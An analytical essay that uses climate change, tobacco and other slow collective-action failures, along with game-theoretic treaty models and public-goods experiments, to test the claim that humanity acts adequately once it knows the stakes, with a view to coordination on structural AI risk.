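# Climate change and other slow collective-action failures, and what they imply for coordination on AI risk

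## The claim that humanity acts once it knows the stakes

For decades, governments have understood the dangers of climate change, antimicrobial resistance (microbes' ability to survive the drugs used against them) and nuclear weapons. They have had ways to reduce each danger, but have done less than they themselves called necessary. The usual explanation is that these are collective-action problems, in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each party has a reason not to. Countries do sometimes solve such problems. Under a 1987 treaty, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

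This record bears on a debate about artificial intelligence. Some of the risks that researchers attribute to AI are structural, meaning that they come from competition and incentives and would exist even if no system malfunctioned and nobody misused one. Companies and states would have to coordinate to reduce these risks. Some people expect that they will, because they think humanity acts adequately against a grave danger once the stakes are widely known. We call this the mobilization claim. Some versions of it are much stronger than others, and evidence that refutes one version may barely weaken another.

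### Adams's law

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, held the strongest version of this claim, which he called the law of slow-moving disasters. *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything”*, which includes a phone interview with him, quotes the law as "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". Adams applied it to the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. He thought the Singularity very probable and expected it to turn out all right.

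He gave four examples. Thomas Malthus predicted that a growing population would run out of food, but farmers improved their technology. When Adams was a child, people generally assumed that a nuclear war would destroy the world, and so far there has been none. Forecasters expected the oil to be gone by now, but the industry kept finding new ways to extract it. People also expected US debt to wreck the country's economy, but the deficit was shrinking and the stock market was rising when Adams wrote.

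Readers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, disputed most of this list. One pointed out that Malthus had predicted food would run out if the population grew without limit, and had said that such growth was not inevitable. Other objections were that a shrinking deficit still adds to the debt, and that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union collapsed. The collapse surprised almost everyone and followed several close brushes with a nuclear launch, so it is a stretch to say that people saw a disaster coming and found a way round it. Another reader wondered how many of the four would ever have become disasters, given that the media like to predict them.

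The food and oil examples are also poor evidence about dangers that require people to make sacrifices mainly for the benefit of strangers. In both cases, the people who supplied the remedy profited from it. A farmer with better yields has more grain to sell, and a company that reaches new oil can sell it.

Under the review, one reader listed counterexamples: the Mongols, Hitler, pre-industrial deforestation, tobacco, overfishing, the African slave trade and antibiotic resistance, though the reader thought it was too early to judge the last. Another reader objected that it was unclear what "fixed in time" would mean for most of these. This reader said the Mongols alone were several disasters. The Mamluks in Cairo organised an excellent defence once they saw that they were next after Baghdad, whereas Song China had watched Genghis Khan assemble his army for decades. The reader argued that before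 judging a response, one must define the disaster, the period and who was responsible for responding.

A third participant answered that Adams's law requires much less than that. Adams did not specify who does the fixing, so it doesn't matter whose job it was, and a problem that is still getting worse is not fixed by any definition. Medical researchers had established at least six decades earlier that smoking kills, yet the number of smokers worldwide and the rate at which smoking killed people were both still rising. The participant argued that smoking deaths should have peaked by 2000, because death rates in developed countries were falling by then and only inadequate tobacco control seemed to have kept the rest of the world from following.

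The tobacco example probably refutes the law as Adams worded it, though a defender can still dispute other examples. When another LessWrong reader named climate change as a disaster that had happened despite the warnings, someone asked whether any disaster had happened. A defender can also define "see" so strictly that people never count as having seen a disaster they failed to avert. That saves the law, but the law then gives no reason to expect a good outcome in the next case.

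### Schubert's sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) made the more careful claim that people who predict the future tend to underestimate how much others will do to avoid a bad outcome, as if everyone were going to sleepwalk into it. His examples were Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and scarce resources, and Y2K, the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. He thought most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked with determination to prevent it.

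He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than reasoning about how people will react to it. Forecasters also confuse predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what will happen unless somebody acts), and a warning is too gloomy if read as a prediction. Schubert noted that this confusion might be useful. Everyone knows that people will take some action, so "disaster, if nobody acts" is not very alarming. An unconditional forecast of disaster alarms people more, though it turns out false if they respond.

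Readers gave counterexamples here too. Diplomats had more than a month to resolve the crisis before the First World War, but did not. Germany invaded the Soviet Union even though many of its generals had concluded that it must never again fight on two fronts. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet the crew failed to fill the lifeboats. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders assumed that the monetary authorities had systemic risk under control. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people sleepwalk into disasters less often than forecasters expect, not that they never do. He called this a *pro tanto* consideration, meaning that it favours optimism but other considerations may outweigh it. He contrasted it with Adams's law, which is an overall judgement of the evidence.

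The discussion led Schubert to add a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may come too fast. People may be unable to see it clearly beforehand, or it may not be salient enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns. Conflict or free riding may block a response, and the technical problem may be harder than it first looked. Schubert mentioned climate change under both salience and free riding. He also guessed that people do not distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that do not, and concluded that one should estimate the amount of sleepwalking separately for each risk.

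Adams's law and Schubert's claim have to be tested differently. Suppose forecasters expect six of ten known dangers to end in disaster, and three do. Any one of those three is enough to refute Adams's law. Schubert's claim is true, because the forecasters were too gloomy. If eight had ended in disaster, his claim would have been false for this group, though no single disaster could have shown that. Each failure weakens a claim about a tendency, but only a count of successes and failures can settle it.

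It is hard to count how often humanity fails to respond adequately to a known threat. One of Schubert's readers asked for a representative sample of predictions and warnings, and admitted that it was easy to think of examples on either side. Climate change, antimicrobial resistance and nuclear weapons are not a representative sample, since people discuss them largely because the response has disappointed. These cases can refute the claim that humanity always does enough, and weaken the more usual claim that it nearly always does, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

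Schubert warned that optimistic predictions, like pessimistic ones, can be self-defeating, because people who are sure that others will deal with a danger may do less about it.

### Latent and exercised control

People who are confident about the future often concede that nobody is steering at present, but they believe humanity could steer if it had to. This is a belief in latent collective control, a power over its own course that humanity has but is not using. Exercised collective control is that power in use, and the evidence for it is coordinated action that changes the outcome. If the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange mainly because the Soviet Union collapsed, the good outcome was lucky and is little evidence that anyone was in control.

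Humanity's ability to act together against a danger is hard to verify while it goes unused. We have to look at times when people had every reason to use it, such as when a grave danger was widely known and they could afford to reduce it. If they acted together and the danger receded, the ability was real. If they did not, either they lacked the ability or they had it and knowing about the danger was not enough to make them use it. We cannot tell which from the failure alone. Both possibilities should worry anyone who counts on humanity to respond to the next danger, but the remedies differ. In the second case, the task is to get people to use an ability they already have.

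People can have a power, know that they need it and still leave it unused. This may seem odd if we treat humanity as one person. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that social theorists make a basic mistake when they infer a group's behaviour from the interests of its members.

### Fifty states

In a simple model, 50 identical states emit the same pollutant. A state that cuts its emissions gives up 10.5 units of value, and every state, including that one, gains 1. The world as a whole gains 50 units from the cut, but a state that acts alone receives only 1 of them, for a net loss of 9.5. If all 50 states act, each receives 50 units and gives up 10.5, for a net gain of 39.5.

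The example uses a simple model of treaties from Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). If *z* states cooperate, a state that stays out receives *bz* and a state that cooperates receives −*c* + *dz*. Setting *b* and *d* to 1 and *c* to 10.5 gives the following payoffs.

| Number of other states that cut | Payoff to a state that cuts | Payoff to a state that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
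| 0 | −9.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 25 | 15.5 | 25 |
| 49 | 39.5 | 49 |

In every row, a state does better by 9.5 if it does not cut, so no state cuts and each ends up with 0 instead of 39.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. A state that benefits from others' cuts without making its own is free riding. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the incentive to free ride can also stop anyone from contributing, so there can be a free rider problem even when nobody is free riding.

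Every state knows all the figures, so ignorance does not explain this result, and discovering that the danger is worse than they thought need not change anything. If each cut were worth 3 to every state, three times as much as before, universal action would gain each state 139.5, but a state that acted alone would still lose 7.5 and so would have no reason to start. A state acting in its own interest will cut only if its own cut is worth more than 10.5 to itself. This is a serious problem for the mobilization claim that wide knowledge of the stakes is sufficient for adequate action.

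Within a country, a government can solve the problem by fining those who do not contribute. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, stresses that an outside enforcer could sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between states. Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest.

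Some shared dangers are easier to handle than this because they are assurance games, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the others do too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch hare alone. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. It is stable for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone.

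The 50 states would be playing an assurance game if the cuts were worthless unless all 50 made them, in which case each state would receive the full 50. If the other 49 have cut, the last state gets 39.5 by cutting and 0 by not cutting, so it cuts. Knowing the stakes matters much more in this game, but it is still not enough without trust. A state that cuts while another holds out loses its 10.5, so cutting is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will cut is above 21 per cent. If the other states decide independently, each must be about 97 per cent likely to cut for the chance that all 49 do so to be that high.

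Whether countries face a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the danger, and partly on what they know about it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes how a known threshold for catastrophe could turn cutting emissions into a coordination game. A large emitter that was confident the others would act would have its own reason to act, because its action would prevent the catastrophe. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett complains that people often overlook the difference between the two games. They notice that many international problems need only coordination, and infer that cooperation in general is not very difficult.

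The example ignores differences between states and changes of government. It also assumes that whoever cuts emissions shares in the benefit, which is roughly true of a nation that lasts for centuries but not of the people alive in it at a given time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, old and rich people today pass most of the harm from their emissions on to people who are young or not yet born. Among individuals, then, climate change may not be a collective-action problem, because those who would have to act would not all gain if everyone did.

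### Three questions for each case

The dispute over tobacco and the Mongols shows how easily this kind of argument becomes one about definitions. Asking the same three questions about every case keeps the argument on the facts.

The mobilization claim is about wide knowledge, so a danger that only a few specialists understood does not test it. It also matters who knew, because the people who understand a danger are often not the people who can act on it. One LessWrong reader mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which several organisations each held part of the warning. In other cases, those responsible knew what they were doing but did not regard it as a disaster, as with the slave traders.

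If no affordable remedy was available, a failure to act reflects a lack of means and is little evidence about collective control. A remedy is affordable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, counting all parties together. By this measure, the 50 states can easily afford to cut emissions, although each would lose by cutting alone.

How far action fell short depends on the standard. The weakest standard is whether the problem is still getting worse. A stricter one is what comparable countries achieved, which is how the LessWrong reader arrived at the year 2000 for tobacco. A third is whether governments met the targets they adopted, a standard they can hardly object to. But meeting a target proves less than it seems to. States comply with nearly all the treaties they sign, and Barrett mentions that this may be because they sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway.

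## Climate change: what was known, promised and done

Carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning coal, oil and gas builds up in the atmosphere and traps heat. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius. In 1958, the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measurements that showed the amount rising year by year. Few people outside the field took much notice until the 1980s.

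### From the Charney report to the IPCC

In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to assess how reliable climate models were. The group estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and saw no reason to expect the effects to be negligible. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Charney's group noted that the oceans would delay the warming by absorbing heat, and the foreword to its report therefore warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

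The oil industry was making similar forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government projections of the time. Their average skill score was 72 per cent, on a scale where a perfect forecast gets 100 per cent and a forecast of no warming gets zero. Meanwhile, ExxonMobil publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

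Climate change became front-page news in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The projections he presented have skill scores of 38 to 66 per cent, lower than Exxon's average. Days later, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in CO2 emissions by 2005. In his presidential campaign that year, George H. W. Bush promised to act on the greenhouse effect, and Margaret Thatcher spoke about it at the United Nations in 1989.

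In its first report, published in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface. It expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked. Holding CO2 at its 1990 concentration would have required immediately cutting emissions by more than 60 per cent. The IPCC was more cautious than Hansen about what had already happened, and thought that scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the human effect unequivocally. A government in 1990 could therefore reasonably doubt that people had caused the warming so far, but it had much less reason to doubt that further emissions would cause more.

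### Four agreements

Governments responded quickly, at least on paper. The table lists each agreement with the world's CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement that year. The emissions figures are rounded and come from the Global Carbon Project, a scientific consortium that compiles global carbon data.

| Year | Agreement | Main promise | Emissions that year (billion tonnes of CO2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
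| 1992 | UN climate convention | Prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate; rich countries aim to return to 1990 emissions by 2000 | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Industrial countries cut emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 | 24 |
| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | Keep warming below 2°C through voluntary national pledges | 32 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C | 35 |

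By 2025, the figure had reached about 38 billion tonnes, some two thirds more than when governments signed the 1992 convention.

The industrial countries as a group returned to their 1990 emissions by 2000, but mainly because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed. US emissions were about 14 per cent higher in 2000 than in 1990.

Kyoto set binding targets only for industrial countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada withdrew in 2011. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first round met their obligations, nine of them with the help of credits for cuts made elsewhere. Even so, global emissions rose throughout. Much of the compliance required no new effort, since Russia and its neighbours had received targets far above what their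 shrunken industries emitted. This fits rather well with Barrett's suspicion that states sign agreements to do what they would have been happy to do anyway.

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The conference only "took note" of an accord that a small group of leaders had drafted in the final hours. The 2015 Paris Agreement was deliberately built on voluntary pledges. Each country writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. The agreement obliges countries to submit pledges, but not to achieve them.

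The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump took the country out in November 2020, President Biden brought it back three months later, and a second withdrawal under Trump took effect in January 2026. That month, Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. No other country had left the agreement when Reuters reviewed thirty years of climate conferences in November 2025.

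The most recent of these conferences, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It ran two days late and was the first since Copenhagen to end without an overall political agreement, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the final text. More than 130 parties, including the EU, Britain and many small island states, refused to adopt a text that omitted the need to move away from them. Governments had already agreed on that phrase at COP28 in Dubai three years earlier, so the dispute was about whether to repeat it.

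In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) instead attributed the collapse mainly to the EU's threat to walk out. In their account, many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it was weak on money. The conference also did not finish its work on how to raise countries' ambitions for cutting emissions.

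Delegates did adopt what Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) called "fairly limited or procedural outcomes" on support for workers and for countries struck by climate disasters. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed a pledge to get 35 per cent of the energy consumers use from electricity by 2035. The pledge does not require the electricity to be clean.

### The emissions gap in 2026

Since 2010, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published an annual report on the emissions gap, the difference between what countries are doing and what their temperature goals require. To calculate the gap for 2035, UNEP first estimates what the world would emit that year if countries delivered their pledges. Some pledges are conditional, for instance on money from abroad, so UNEP makes one estimate with them and one without. It then uses models to find how much the world could emit in 2035 on a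 path that keeps warming within a given limit with a given probability, and subtracts this from each estimate.

UNEP's seventeenth Emissions Gap Report came out on 21 October 2026, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post, reproduces much of its executive summary. UNEP estimated 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, counting all greenhouse gases by their warming effect in CO2 equivalent. That is 0.1 billion less than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion either way, so it is unclear whether emissions rose or fell. CO2 from fossil fuels increased, but a drop in emissions from land use offset this, partly because 2025 had fewer wildfires than the exceptional year before. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

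About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. The next table compares the cuts these pledges would bring, if every country delivered in full, with the cuts UNEP considers necessary.

| Change from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledged | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to exceed 1.5°C as little as possible | −18% | −45% |

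A 15 per cent cut by 2035 would leave emissions just under 50 billion tonnes, and a 45 per cent cut would bring them to about 32 billion, which suggests a gap of about 17 or 18 billion tonnes. UNEP puts the gap at 16 billion, and at 6 billion for the 2°C limit. The rough calculation differs from UNEP's figure because the percentages are rounded midpoints of wide ranges. The necessary cut of 45 per cent, for example, could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent, depending on the scenario.

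UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by the end of the century if current policies continue, and 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their pledges. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) reports that the pledges submitted over the past year made almost no difference. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who contributed to UNEP's report, wrote in a summary of it that warming would stay at 2.1°C if countries also reached their long-term targets of net zero, the point at which they remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. Even this more hopeful estimate is above the limit that governments set in Paris.

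UNEP's main finding is that the world will soon exceed 1.5°C of warming, a crossing its report calls "imminent and unavoidable". The limit refers to an average over decades, and individual years have already passed it. According to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5C and must now remove carbon*, UNEP had first described staying below 1.5°C as impossible, rather than just unlikely, in another report a month earlier. On the best path that remains, warming probably peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air and storing it permanently. This is about eight years of present CO2 emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is possible.

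This finding changed how UNEP measures the gap. The previous report used a path on which the world would have begun cutting emissions in 2020, which would put the 2035 gap at 25 billion tonnes. UNEP now uses a path that starts in 2025 and allows more warming, which reduces the gap to 16 billion. Rogelj (2026) warned readers not to mistake this for progress, because the gap shrank "because the benchmark has worsened". Anyone who followed only the size of the gap would have thought governments were catching up, when they had in fact lost their more ambitious goal that year.

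### The case for partial success

Projected warming would probably be higher without any climate policy. When governments met in Paris, their pledges implied 3°C to 3.5°C of warming, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The estimate was still 3.2°C in 2019, according to Scoop's *UN emissions report*, and had fallen to between 2.3°C and 2.5°C by 2025. Projections based only on policies already in force fell by about 1°C over the same decade, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. That is about two thirds of the total warming allowed by the more ambitious Paris goal.

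Growth in emissions has slowed too, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year in the quarter-century after 1990 to 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. In October 2025, the UN for the first time projected an absolute fall in global emissions, of about 10 per cent between 2019 and 2035. Aris (2026), in *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035*, compares this with the 60 per cent cut that scientists considered necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C.

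Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate convention, told Reuters that without the conferences the world would be heading for 5°C of warming. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the figure depends on what one thinks would have happened otherwise. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that the scenario researchers often used for a world without climate policy, with warming close to 5°C, had become increasingly implausible because it assumed an enormous expansion of coal. If the world was never going to burn that much coal, avoiding 5°C is weak evidence that collective action succeeded. The fall of about 1°C in projected warming since Paris is better evidence, because it is the difference between two estimates of where actual policies were leading. But part of that fall comes from changes in method, to which UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement in its 2025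 report.

The estimated warming under countries' pledges rose from at most 2.5°C in the 2025 report to 2.6°C in the 2026 report, because the US withdrew and researchers revised their figures for past emissions.

### Policy and cheap technology

Emissions can grow more slowly because governments restrict or tax them, or because clean energy has become cheaper than the alternatives. Only the government measures are clearly a response to the danger, so it matters how much each cause contributed.

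Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. They first used statistical methods to find sudden drops in a country's emissions from electricity, industry, buildings or transport that economic growth and similar factors did not explain. They then checked which policies the country had introduced around that time, whereas most evaluations start from a policy and estimate its effect. They found 63 such drops, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Most followed a combination of measures. Subsidies or bans alone seldom produced a large drop, but often did when combined with a tax or a carbon price. In Britain, for example, emissions from power stations fell sharply after the government set a minimum carbon price and planned the closure of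 coal plants.

These results show that governments know how to cut emissions but have rarely done so on a large scale. Even the upper figure of 1.8 billion tonnes, for all 63 cases together, is only about 3 per cent of what the world emitted in 2025. But the method misses gradual effects, so it probably understates what policy achieved. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) compared emissions across 133 countries with the number of climate laws each had passed, and credited those laws with saving 5.9 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2016 alone. Their estimate may overstate the effect of policy, because countries that pass many climate laws may differ in other ways that also reduce emissions. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

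The effect of cheaper technology is easier to see. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new solar farms cost about 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010, and electricity from new onshore wind farms about 70 per cent less. People now install solar panels for reasons that have little to do with the climate. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Christiana Figueres, who led the UN climate body during the Paris talks, told Reuters that industry has replaced governments in driving the transition.

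But governments did much to make solar panels cheap. The United States paid for early research, Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed generators a high price for solar electricity. These programmes created a market, and Chinese manufacturers, with support from their government, expanded to supply it. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) estimated that policies to enlarge the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012.

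Cheap technology would also solve the problem of the 50 states. If a few of them pay to develop a technology that lowers the cost of a cut from 10.5 units to below 1, every state gains by cutting, whatever the others do. Something like this has begun to happen in electricity. Treaties had little to do with it, because Germany deliberately spent public money without waiting for other countries to promise the same. That spending changed the outcome for everyone, and it is probably the best evidence in the climate record that governments have some control over that outcome.

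So far, though, cheap clean energy has mostly met new demand instead of replacing fossil fuels. Investment in clean energy reached $2.2 trillion in 2024, against about $1 trillion for fossil fuels, but the International Energy Agency still expected coal use to stay near its record through 2027. Cheap solar panels encourage people to build solar power, but don't always give them a reason to close coal plants that are already running.

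### Knowledge, means and shortfall

Ignorance excuses very little of this record. By 1990 the heads of major governments had heard the warning, and in 1992 they put it into a treaty that nearly every state joined. The public knows too. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 89 per cent wanted their government to do more about climate change and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to help. People may know of the danger in general terms without grasping the stakes, and a survey answer doesn't commit them to act. But if the mobilization claim requires a deeper understanding than this, it will rarely apply to any danger.

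It is harder to say whether an affordable remedy existed in the early years. Solar power was far too expensive in 1990, but other means were available. France had raised the nuclear share of its electricity from under a tenth in the early 1970s to about three quarters by 1990 to reduce its dependence on oil. Its CO2 emissions fell by about a fifth in the 1980s. Countries could also have used energy more efficiently and cleared less forest.

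Economists long disagreed about how much action was worth its cost. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government (2006) put the cost of stabilising the climate at about 1 per cent of world output a year and the damage from doing nothing at 5 per cent or more. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, gave less weight to people in the distant future and favoured a carbon tax that started low and rose. In a 2018 version of his model, the best policy still let the world warm by about 3.5°C by 2100. By that standard, present policies would already be more than adequate. Martin Hänsel and colleagues (2020) updated the model with newer climate science and damage estimates and a wider range of expert views on how to value the future, and most of the resulting paths met the Paris goals. In 2022, the IPCC estimated that measures costing $100 or less per tonne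 could cut global emissions to half their 2019 level by 2030. It also found that in most studies the global benefits of limiting warming to 2°C exceed the costs.

Climate change is still getting worse, so the response has so far failed by even the weakest standard. Warming continues even if emissions stay level, because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere. UNEP estimates that emitting at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to the eventual peak temperature every five years.

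Most countries have done poorly compared with what some have achieved. Britain roughly halved its emissions between 1990 and 2023 while its economy grew. Some of that reduction came from importing goods it used to make, but its emissions fell even when those from imports are included.

Governments have also missed the more ambitious form of the target they set in Paris. They could still keep warming below 2°C, but their pledges are not enough to do so. Some countries are on course to meet their pledges, but Rogelj notes that they have typically promised smaller emissions cuts than were going to happen anyway.

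## Why climate mitigation has fallen short

Economists usually attribute this record to free riding. Other researchers blame uncertainty about how much warming is too much, or conflict within countries between those who would lose from climate policy and those who would gain. Governments may also have expected moderate harm and responded moderately. In that case, the response to climate change is weak evidence of how humanity responds to a danger it considers grave.

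### Why the treaty stops at 11 members

The 50 identical states could try to solve their problem with a treaty. Each cut costs the state that makes it 10.5 units and gives every state 1. Suppose any state may join or leave, and the members decide together whether to cut and always keep their word. Barrett asks which such treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

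If all *k* members of a treaty cut emissions, each receives *k* units and gives up 10.5. Ten members would each lose 0.5 by cutting, so they do nothing, but eleven would each gain 0.5, so they cut.

| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 11 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 12 | 11 |
| 50 | 39.5 | no outsiders | 49 |

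Each member of a treaty of 12 gains 1.5 units but would gain 11 by leaving, because the other 11 would still benefit from cutting and would continue. A member of a treaty of 11 stays, because the other ten would stop cutting if it left, and it would gain nothing. Outsiders don't join the 11, since their gain would fall from 11 to 1.5. The stable treaty therefore has 11 members, who gain 0.5 each, while the 39 outsiders gain 11 each. Together, the 50 states gain 434.5 units, 22 per cent of the 1,975 they would gain if all of them cut.

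If a country leaves a climate treaty and the remaining members respond by no longer cutting their emissions, they punish themselves as well as the country that left. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* makes this point when it applies the same theory of treaties to disease. The threat to stop cutting emissions is therefore believable only if the treaty is so small that one departure makes it worthless to the rest.

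In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each member. This is a problem for the mobilization claim. If the states discover that each cut is worth 3 units to each of them instead of 1, the ratio falls from 10.5 to 3.5 and the stable treaty shrinks from 11 members to 4. Four members now gain enough from one another's cuts to keep cutting if a fifth leaves, so a fifth has no reason to stay. The treaty then secures only 8 per cent of the possible gain. If a cut cost 49.5 units and was worth 1 to each state, all 50 would join, but each would gain only half a unit. Barrett concludes that countries can sustain the least cooperation where they need it most.

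The limit is still 11 when states deal with one another year after year and can punish a member that cheats by making it cut emissions alone for a year while the others pollute. In a treaty of 11, each of the others gets 1 unit during that year and would get only 0.5 if they all went straight back to cutting, so they have a reason to impose the penalty. In a treaty of 50, each would get 1 by imposing the penalty and 39.5 if they all went straight back to cutting, so they would rather forgive the cheat at once, and the cheat knows it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found with two other models that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

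The model only partly fits the climate treaties. It predicts a few committed members and many outsiders, but nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement. Years before Paris, Barrett argued that countries can also negotiate a treaty that everyone joins but that requires too little of each, because a more demanding one would need punishments that nobody would carry out. This describes Paris well, but a theory that can explain both a small, strict treaty and a large, lax one is difficult to prove wrong. Its pessimistic conclusion also depends on its assumptions. If states can scrap a treaty and negotiate another, a member that leaves a large treaty risks ending up with a much worse one, so larger treaties can survive.

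### Experiments with a known target

A known threshold for disaster turns prevention into an assurance game, in which cooperation should be much easier. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested this with real money. They divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. Players could see what the others had paid so far but couldn't talk. If a group had collected €120 by the end, its members kept their remaining money; otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

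| Risk of losing everything | Expected money left if everyone pays €2 a round | Expected money left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups with a 10 per cent risk were right not to pay, since the target cost more than it was worth. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying had the same average payoff. Only the failures at 90 per cent are troubling, because success would have left each player with five times as much, on average, as doing nothing. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed by a small margin. This was worse than contributing nothing, because their members gave up about half their money and then usually lost the rest.

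Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributed these failures mainly to the ban on talking. He calculated that if the six players could sign a treaty to pay €20 each, nobody would leave it. If one did, the other five would pay only €84 between them, or €16.80 each. The deserter could then pay the missing €36, or pay nothing and face the 90 per cent risk. Either way, the deserter would expect to end up with €4, compared with €20 under the treaty.

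Later experiments support him. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) let some groups make nonbinding pledges about how much they would pay. Seven of ten groups reached the target with pledges and five of ten without. When some players started out richer than others, pledges made more difference, raising the number of groups that reached the target from two to six. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), which tested groups of up to 11, an even simpler form of communication was enough. But agreement does not guarantee fair shares. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players began with between €20 and €60, and the poorer players sometimes contributed twice as much as the richer ones.

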